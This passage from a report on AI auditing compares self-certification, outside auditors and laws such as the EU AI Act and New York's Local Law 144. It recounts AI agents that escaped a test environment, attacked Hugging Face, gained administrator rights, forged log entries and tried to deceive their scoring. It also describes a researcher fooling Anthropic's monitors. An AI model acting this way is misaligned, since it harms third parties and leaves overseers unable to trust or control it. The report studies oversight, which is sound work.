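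Cost is an obvious reason for this. The Pentagon estimated that CMMC assessments would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, with the basic self-assessment at the low end. For a machine shop with ten employees and one small defence contract, the most expensive assessment could exceed the profit on the contract.

Outside checks are also slow where checkers are scarce. The Cyber AB counts a little over 110 authorised assessment organisations and about 1,100 certified assessors. Between early 2025 and August 2026, they certified about 2,000 contractors. The Pentagon has 200,000 suppliers. Not all of them would need a certificate, but GAO found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. If an AI operator updates its agent every week, customers may be using a version the auditor never saw by the time an outside firm finishes a three-month audit.

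Inside knowledge is also useful early on, because a company's engineers can test a product while they are still designing it, when faults are cheap to fix. An outsider who comes in at the end can usually only pass or fail it.

A company that certifies itself can still be held accountable. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly gives the American government a false statement to win payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a manager's refusal to look is no defense. The act also lets an employee sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, normally between 15 and 30%, which gives insiders a reason to expose what the company is hiding.

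A bad outside check can be worse than none. Plants in Gujarat paid for their own audits, and the reports that reached the regulator under an independent firm's name often contained invented figures. If the plants had signed the same figures themselves, the regulator would at least have known whose word it was taking.

The case is strongest where a false statement is likely to cost more than it gains. If a false claim is worth g to a company, and there is a probability p that someone will expose it, then a company that thinks only of money will be honest when the penalty F satisfies:

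F > g / p

Suppose a contractor saves $100,000 by falsely claiming to meet the security requirements. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to deter it. If a government assessor re-checks 20% of contractors, as the colleges re-checked 20% of readings in Gujarat, a penalty above $500,000 is enough. A $4.6 million settlement would deter this contractor only if it thought the chance of exposure was above about 2%. If the false claim also won a large contract, the contractor would gain much more, so the penalty or the number of checks would have to rise.

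The Volkswagen case shows that a large penalty can fail to deter. In 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion with car owners and regulators. The people who approved the emissions-cheating software evidently thought nobody would find it, which was reasonable while every official check used the same test procedure.

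Later checks therefore have to be ones the company cannot foresee. The American car safety regulator buys new cars from dealers as any customer would, has laboratories test them, and can order a recall. This works because the manufacturer's claim is precise, anyone can buy the product, and the car the regulator buys is the same as the ones people drive. Checking after the sale is also a tolerable risk for most faults, since a recall can repair them before many people are hurt, but it is too late for a fault that could kill thousands of people at once.

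Some claims about an AI agent meet these conditions. If an operator declares that its agent refuses to send email outside the firm, a client can test this on any day and easily expose a false declaration. The client cannot test a claim that a person approved every email in March. Unless a second writer kept a record, p is close to zero and even a huge penalty would do little. Self-certification is also more reasonable for an agent that summarises public documents than for one that can send confidential papers to anyone.

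### Other ways to appoint and pay a checker

When self-certification isn't enough, the usual remedy is for the company to hire its own outside auditor. There are at least four ways to make the auditor less dependent on the company, and they can be combined because choosing an auditor and paying one are separate decisions.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who bears the cost | How pressure could return |
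|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | Companies, by a fixed formula | Large contributors influence the fund or threaten to leave |
| Assignment | A regulator or a lottery | The company or a fund | The company offers the checker side payments or future work |
| Insurer | The insurer | The company, through its premium | Insurers compete for clients by asking for less |
| Public body | The government | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | Ministers cut the budget or protect a favoured industry |

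Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund for assessing general-purpose AI models. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on such models, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit organisation would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and assign each assessor to a different company after a set period. They also want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference.

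If a fund chose the assessors, a company could not punish a harsh one by withholding its next contract. But if contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes its results can stop paying, and the fund's managers would know this when they chose assessors. A compulsory levy would be harder to escape. The PCAOB already charges one, although it pays for inspecting auditors and not for the audits.

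Assigning an auditor to a company prevents it from shopping for a lenient one, even if the company still pays a fixed fee. But a newly assigned auditor has to learn the client's systems from scratch. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this takes a lot of work, as in financial audit, assignments should last longer than a year. Audits of AI agents would probably also need longer assignments, because the auditor has to read an agent's harness and find every route by which the agent can send data. The assigning body also needs a pool of competent auditors who do not sell other services to the same companies, and they may be hard to find in a small field.

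Insurers have a better reason than most to want accurate inspections, because they pay if the checker misses something. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now also inspect cars and medical devices. An insurer could similarly charge an AI operator less if the operator's agent passed an inspection by someone the insurer chose.

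But an insurer has an interest in preventing only the losses its policy covers. If an agent leaks a client's papers and the law does not make the operator pay, the leak costs the insurer nothing. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurance would need clear liability laws to work. They also point out that harm from AI could be global, unlike a boiler explosion or a car crash. Insurers set premiums from records of many small, separate accidents, but have no such record for a fault that affects every copy of a model on the same day.

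Public inspectors don't depend on fees or insurance premiums from the company they inspect, and the Pentagon already uses them for the most sensitive contractors, at level 3. The Cyber AB considers it infeasible for the government to inspect all the others. It has an interest in that view because it accredits private assessors, but the view is consistent with the shortage of staff. Pressure can also affect public inspectors. Gujarat introduced private audits in 1996 because people thought the state's own inspections were failing.

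Under any of these arrangements, someone could also re-check a random sample of the checker's work, as the colleges did. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that their whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, including the pollution equipment that plants bought, and produced about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

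## How outside evaluators check frontier AI developers now

Outside evaluators of *frontier* models, the most capable AI models, depend on the developer even if they take no money from it. Before release, only the developer can give them access to the model, logs of what it did and the people who built it. The developer can also choose not to invite them back.

### What the developer supplies

When a developer brings in an outside evaluator before a release, the work usually goes roughly like this:

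1. *Scope.* The two sides agree on what the evaluator will test, typically in a confidential contract. Readers of the results may never learn what the developer kept off the list.
2. *Model.* The developer provides a version of the model, normally through an API, an interface that lets the evaluator's programs send prompts and receive replies. The evaluator has to trust that customers will get the same version with the same safeguards.
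3. *Information.* The developer provides documents and answers questions. The evaluator has to trust that the answers are true and that nothing important is missing.
4. *Tests.* The evaluator runs its own tests. This step depends least on the developer's word, although the developer controls how long the access lasts and how many requests the evaluator can send.
5. *Review.* The developer reads the draft, asks for corrections and, if the contract allows, removes confidential material or delays publication.
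6. *Publication.* The evaluator publishes a report, or the developer summarises the results in a *system card*, the document it issues with a new model.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside evaluation of frontier AI developers as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. Most studied what a model could do, and few looked at how the company made decisions about risk. Companies often updated their systems after an evaluation without inviting outside evaluators back, and some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

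Even an evaluator with better access may have to rely on the developer's answers. In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. That confidence depended on OpenAI answering truthfully. METR could examine GPT-5's written reasoning for itself. It used AI to review the reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

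The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading developers, describes three jobs for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods. They can apply their own methods, including attempts to bypass the safeguards. They can also supplement the developer's team with expertise or extra staff. Only an assessor that chooses its own methods comes close to independent evaluation. The ISO/IEC vocabulary would class the work of an assessor that joins the developer's team and works under its direction as a first-party check. The phrase "external testing" in a system card, without further detail, could refer to any of these jobs.

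### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an audit could have missed. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Main methods | What it cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a model through an API, including its written reasoning; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests; limited attempts to break safeguards; interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
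| 2, moderate | Some access to model internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3, high | All models, training data and relevant decisions, over several years | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that compromises the monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
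| 4, very high | Also tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, and inspections at short notice | Hardware attestation; several separate audit teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so a company could train a second, more dangerous model without disclosing it and still pass. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a level 1 conclusion, the auditor tested a system through an API for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They accept that some other fields would not call such limited work an audit. The work still provides better evidence than a self-assessment because the auditor ran its own tests.

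A level 2 auditor draws its conclusions mainly from evidence it gathers itself, over months. It can catch a company that is careless or publishes only its best test results, but it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it and that the areas it sampled are typical. An auditor can expect to detect most deliberate concealment only at level 3 or above, and at level 3 someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Level 4 is meant for cases where neither side trusts the other, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

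The lower levels also allow what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. An auditor might approve a chatbot before the company connects it to a new tool, or examine the main product while a riskier model runs inside the company. METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. About two weeks later, Sol took part in an attack on another company, but about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that no evaluation of Sol would have covered.

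Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. They thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027, if companies and funders invested enough. Some of them work for METR and other organisations that evaluate models, and would benefit if audits became normal. No published audit seems to have claimed level 2 since January 2026, although METR's work that year moved towards it.

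### METR's risk report on four companies

In February and March 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, to find out whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR used evidence from the companies and from its own work. It published the findings in May as the Frontier Risk Report, which its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises.

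| Question | What the companies supplied | What METR did itself |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Their most capable internal models, and information on how they used agents | Ran benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks |
| Would they try to do harm? | Private reports of incidents | Recorded cheating in its own tests, and studied public reports |
| Would the company stop them? | Information on model design, training and monitoring | Tested models without written reasoning, and tried to defeat Anthropic's monitoring |

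METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The most useful evidence came from a METR researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic. The researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, a test that an evaluator with only API access could not have run. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. A model has to plan in writing that monitors can read, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors in the same way.

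Other parts of the argument depended on what the companies told METR. METR judged that monitoring an AI's reasoning was likely to work because the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, which it tested by measuring how models performed without written reasoning. But monitoring would be less reliable if a company had trained its model to write reasoning that only looked clear, and METR relied on the companies' statements that they had not done so intentionally.

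METR also said it knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. How reassuring this is depends on how complete the companies' incident reports are, and even an honest company's reports will leave out incidents it didn't notice.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence in the public version. This is a reasonable way to persuade four competitors to open their systems, but the public cannot judge all the evidence.

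This work probably falls between levels 1 and 2 as Brundage and colleagues define them. METR looked beyond a single product and had unusually deep access at Anthropic, but it still relied on company statements at important points. The study also covered a limited period, which ended before OpenAI's agents began using unauthorised message boards during training in May. METR ran a second exercise between August and October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

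### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. Hugging Face's records were in effect a second account of the incident, kept separately from OpenAI's.

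OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, on topics such as what the agents did, why, and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI requested the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, and set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July.

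The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) notes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. So the investigators could explain much of the attack on Hugging Face but not how OpenAI had failed to notice it.

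### How METR discovered that the logs were incomplete

OpenAI supplied all the logs. METR could ask for more but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. The main records were transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of a message board the agents had set up without permission. The evidence improved over three visits.

| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | How complete it was |
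|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | METR could not tell |
| 5 and 6 August | Explanations of how it had selected the data | METR found that the transcripts covered a minority of the activity |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,200 transcripts from a simple search, some of which METR already had | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, by METR's estimate |

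On the second visit, METR tested the transcripts for completeness, much as a financial auditor would. It picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the writer's transcript for only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited METR back to examine a fuller set.

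METR had proposed a wider set of data on 3 August, before the second visit, and offered to go ahead without it if the report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would take too long. OpenAI supplied most of the missing transcripts only after METR had measured the gap and described it in a draft of the report. An evaluator that can publish the limits of its evidence therefore has some bargaining power, even if it can't demand more.

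The check had limits because both records came from OpenAI's systems and the agents had a chance to tamper with them. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that ran it. METR saw no sign that agents had succeeded in deleting messages but could not rule it out. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had planted. The ones METR found were all small tests that were easy to recognise, but it might have missed better forgeries.

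On several other points METR had to accept OpenAI's statements. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July, a period for which METR saw only one transcript. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the attack, and said that even its own researchers had no access to it. This may well have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from questioning the model or testing how it would behave in other situations.

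### A suspect that helped with the investigation

Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. This is a severe case of an evaluator sharing components with the system it evaluates.

The results were uneven. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials and gave its malicious change a harmless description. Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, another analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. METR found no instance of Sol lying, but was not confident it would have noticed one. It checked passages by hand where it could.

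METR says it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI. That seems right, but it does not explain why METR had to use Sol. OpenAI supplied free credits for Sol, and METR used about $400,000 worth, which is within the estimated cost range of an entire level 1 audit. A second model from another developer might have caught some of the charitable readings, though the evidence on shared errors suggests it would have missed others.

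### What OpenAI withheld and what METR added

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and background on how it had trained and used the internal model, citing intellectual property. METR negotiated a statement at the front of the report that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the conclusions beyond those the report discloses. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about what mattered, but they can at least see that METR was free to object.

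Both organisations published their reports on 26 August. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. Forlini compared the two and found that METR and Redwood had added details about how the agents cooperated. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending about 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR found that the agents could already produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it, although media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. Locking away the answers would therefore not have removed the motive for the attack.

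OpenAI's report covered matters outside METR's remit, including the failure of OpenAI's monitoring to alert staff. It omitted the prompt that started the agents' work, as Forlini notes, but METR described the main instructions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Some outsiders therefore examined more than METR could, but OpenAI chose them, and the public learns of their work from OpenAI.

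### Five conditions for evaluators inside companies

After the attack, leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called for *embedded* evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its systems. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations replied with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026. The table compares the letter's five conditions with the terms of the August investigation, which OpenAI and METR had agreed before the letter appeared.

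| Condition in the letter | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. Developers do not own them, do other significant business with them or reward them for particular findings. | METR took no payment but accepted free credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information. |
| Developers embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish disagreements. | METR and Redwood worked as one team of three. |
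| Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. Redaction is quick and protects only specified interests, such as privacy and security. | METR disclosed its scope and terms. OpenAI's right to redact covered anything non-public. |
| Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and funding continues despite them. | OpenAI remained free to decide whether to invite METR again. |
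| Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. | METR received data on request and spoke to nine researchers, but could not search OpenAI's systems. |

The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to write such conditions into agreed terms, and lists early adopters, including METR for its Frontier Risk Report. The signatories want conditions like these to be standard and enforceable. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several evaluation organisations, who could gain work if developers accept the letter. That possible gain is no reason to dismiss the letter, and its conditions on independence and transparency would bind evaluators too.

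A developer could easily meet some conditions. It could let an evaluator publish the terms of its work, or speak to the board, without revealing any trade secrets. Giving an evaluator both full editorial control and employee-level access would be much harder, because the evaluator could then learn almost anything and publish much of it. The third condition is meant to solve this by allowing redaction only for named reasons. But intellectual property is one of those reasons, and OpenAI cited it for many of its redactions in August. A developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about whether a training detail is a trade secret or just embarrassing, so the terms would need to name someone to settle such disputes. Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation for disputes over access, and something similar could work here.

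### Whether closeness weakens independence

METR's two investigations are good evidence that working closely with a developer helps an evaluator. The researcher inside Anthropic could test monitors that outsiders never see, and the team at OpenAI could keep asking how staff had selected the logs. But an evaluator who works this closely with a company also has a reason to avoid annoying it.

In its report on the attack, METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, and OpenAI's comments also led to changes in emphasis and tone. METR stands by its substantive conclusions. Because it disclosed these influences, readers can take them into account, but they can't see what a less cautious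 draft would have contained.

The usual protection against this kind of pressure is to stop taking the client's money, and METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations. It does accept model access and credits from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it also uses that access and those credits for its own research and engineering. A company could therefore punish an unwelcome report by ending the access. Access may matter as much to an organisation that studies unreleased models as the next contract did to an auditor in Gujarat.

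Much of METR's evaluation work requires an invitation from the developer. Of the 15 reports on its list of model evaluations, 12 came from partnerships with developers. METR produced the other three without company involvement, and all of them covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator can study a downloaded model for as long as it likes and publish without the developer's permission, but it won't learn how the developer trained the model or what happened inside the company.

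METR has published unwelcome findings despite these ties. It reported that Anthropic's monitors could be fooled and, in its draft on OpenAI's incident, that the first transcripts were incomplete. A fully detached evaluator would have been freer to criticise but could have discovered neither fact. The best answer is probably for each developer to use several evaluators, as the letter proposes, and for each evaluator to work with many developers. A developer would then gain less by dropping a harsh evaluator, and an evaluator would depend less on any one developer. METR has worked with at least five, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so losing even one would hurt it.

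### The security case for limiting access

Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit outsiders' access. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the safeguards the developer had built around it. Brundage and colleagues say thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Each additional person with access could leak information, and an evaluator who works for several developers could carry ideas between them. Privacy law and export controls may also prohibit a company from sharing some material with certain people.

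The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that repeating a developer's tests exactly may require methods or infrastructure that the developer cannot safely share, and that a detailed description of a safeguard could help someone defeat it. The Forum says outside assessments complement a company's internal work and governance but do not replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. It adds that few outside organisations can yet do rigorous and secure assessments. These points are plausible, but the Forum speaks for developers, and in its account the developer normally decides when to invite an assessor and how much to show. The signatories of the September letter also call embedded evaluation a complement, but to broader outside scrutiny, such as more public information and access for other researchers.

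Other industries already use practical solutions to much of the security problem. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may read the target's secrets without taking part in decisions that could exploit them. An AI developer could likewise have evaluators work on monitored computers on its premises, or divide the material so that no one person sees all of it. The developer already has to manage much of the risk because it gives its own senior staff this kind of access.

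Enclaves could go further because they can keep both the model and the tests secret. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has matched types of access to their security risks and to controls that could reduce those risks. Google supported that project, which suggests that at least one developer sees some value in developing safe forms of access. Security is therefore a good reason to control how an evaluator sees sensitive material, but it is a weaker reason to refuse access altogether and no reason to hide the terms of an evaluation.

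### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a well-run evaluation reduces risk only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies do. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They narrowed the findings down in stages:

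| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about a named model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86.0%) |

To count as a response, a company had to publicly describe a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly link it to the finding. The 154 would therefore still include a flaw that a developer quietly fixed the day after an evaluator reported it, or one whose fix the developer announced without crediting anyone. The share of risks that companies actually ignored could be much lower than 86%.

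The figure does show how little outsiders can verify. A customer who reads about a dangerous weakness in a model usually cannot find a public record of whether the developer fixed it. Developers could improve this with little effort by publishing a reply to each serious finding, including a reason if they decide to do nothing. The evaluator would then need to test again, because the developer's statement that it fixed a flaw is another self-attestation.

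The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in just one of those cases. They compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, responses, repairs and follow-up checks.

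## What laws and standards require of the checker

Few laws yet require an outsider to check an AI system, and most of those let the company being audited choose and pay the auditor. The requirements also depend on what the agent does. Suppose the firm in the email case starts using its agent to rank job applicants. New York City law would require an independent auditor to check the agent if the jobs were in the city, while the European Union's AI Act could allow the company that built the agent to check it itself.

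### Logs and self-assessment under the AI Act

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to *high-risk* systems. These include systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The list covers ranking job applicants but not emailing documents to a lawyer.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people spot risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works. The Act specifies which fields to log, such as the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. For a hiring agent, it leaves most of the choice of what to log to the *provider*, its term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

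The provider and the operator must each keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months, and regulators can ask for them. No outside party has to keep a second record, so a regulator might not notice if a hiring agent's log left out some applicants the agent rejected. Six months may also be too short for an applicant who learns a year later that an agent made the decision.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 sets out two main routes:

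- *Internal control.* The provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process, then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. In ISO/IEC's terms this is a first-party attestation.
- *Notified body.* An outside organisation designated by a national authority examines the quality system and the documentation. It can demand more evidence, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory and, where necessary, examine the trained model.

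The Act prescribes internal control for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied the official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body. AI in products that already have their own approval rules, such as medical devices, follows those rules.

A notified body must be independent of the provider and must not have helped design the system. The provider normally chooses the notified body and pays its fees. When the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

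The Act's preamble limits the role of outside certifiers "at least in an initial phase" because their experience was in product safety, where the risks are different. That is a fair reason to wait, since an incompetent certifier would add cost and little benefit. The European Commission can later extend the notified-body route to other areas in Annex III.

None of this binds providers yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

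### When a developer may do without outside evaluators in Europe

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Meta declined to sign, or by other means.

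Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them for *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires qualified independent outsiders to evaluate them too, with two exceptions. The developer doesn't need outsiders if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified.

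Both exceptions depend largely on the developer's judgement, because the developer compares its model with the older one and decides whether the applicants are good enough. It must justify its decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. If it found no suitable evaluator, it must also account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception addresses a real shortage of evaluators, but a developer could also use it by setting requirements too high for any applicant to meet.

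The Code also covers evaluation after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of the model, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is available for testing. They must publish how they select evaluators, and may not retaliate against those who test in good faith and disclose responsibly. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days. These terms would make an evaluator less dependent on the developer's goodwill than METR was at OpenAI, although the developer still decides who gets access.

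### What an ISO certificate leaves unexamined

An operator can also seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for *AI management systems*. These are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation manages its use of AI. The standard is voluntary, though a customer may insist on it.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for management-system certifiers, by covering what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. The general rules bar a certifier from advising clients on their management systems. They also require a certifier that has carried out a client's internal audits to wait at least two years before certifying that client.

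The operator chooses and pays the certifier. The auditors first review documents, then visit to check whether staff follow the procedures, using interviews, observation and samples of records. A certificate lasts three years, with at least one surveillance audit each calendar year except in recertification years.

For the document agent, an auditor might ask whether the firm assessed the risks before it let the agent send email, and whether someone reviews incidents. The auditor does not have to compare the agent's log with the mail gateway's, or test whether a hidden instruction in a document can make the agent send the document to the press. The certificate may not cover the department that runs the agent, because the organisation proposes the scope. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits putting a management-system mark on a product because buyers might think someone had certified the product itself.

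Some newer schemes do test agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of agents and quarterly retests. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, and so has a commercial interest in the growth of this market. Quarterly tests would still improve on a certificate that doesn't cover the agent's behaviour, provided that buyers can see what the tests covered.

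### New York City's experience with compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few AI audit laws with a record of enforcement. Since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that the tool will be used.

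The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit. Three things disqualify an auditor:

- involvement, past or present, in using, developing or distributing the tool
- a job with the employer or the tool's vendor at any time during the audit
- a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them

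The employer or the vendor can still choose the auditor and pay the fee, and one of them usually supplies the data. The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If an agent puts forward 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so a tool with a ratio of 0.75 can have a valid audit, although the employer may still face a discrimination claim. The audit does not have to examine whether the agent ranks candidates sensibly or treats disabled applicants fairly.

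Few employers seem to have published an audit or a notice to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Someone who finds no audit on a website can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach, because the duty applies only if the tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and the employer judges whether it does.

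Enforcement was also weak. The city department responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints and received two in the two years to June 2025, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. A candidate who doesn't know that software rejected them has little reason to complain, so the low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

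### What Illinois will require from 2028

California and New York require developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Those requirements rely on developers' own documents, while Illinois SB 315 adds independent verification, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require annual third-party compliance audits of large frontier developers. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

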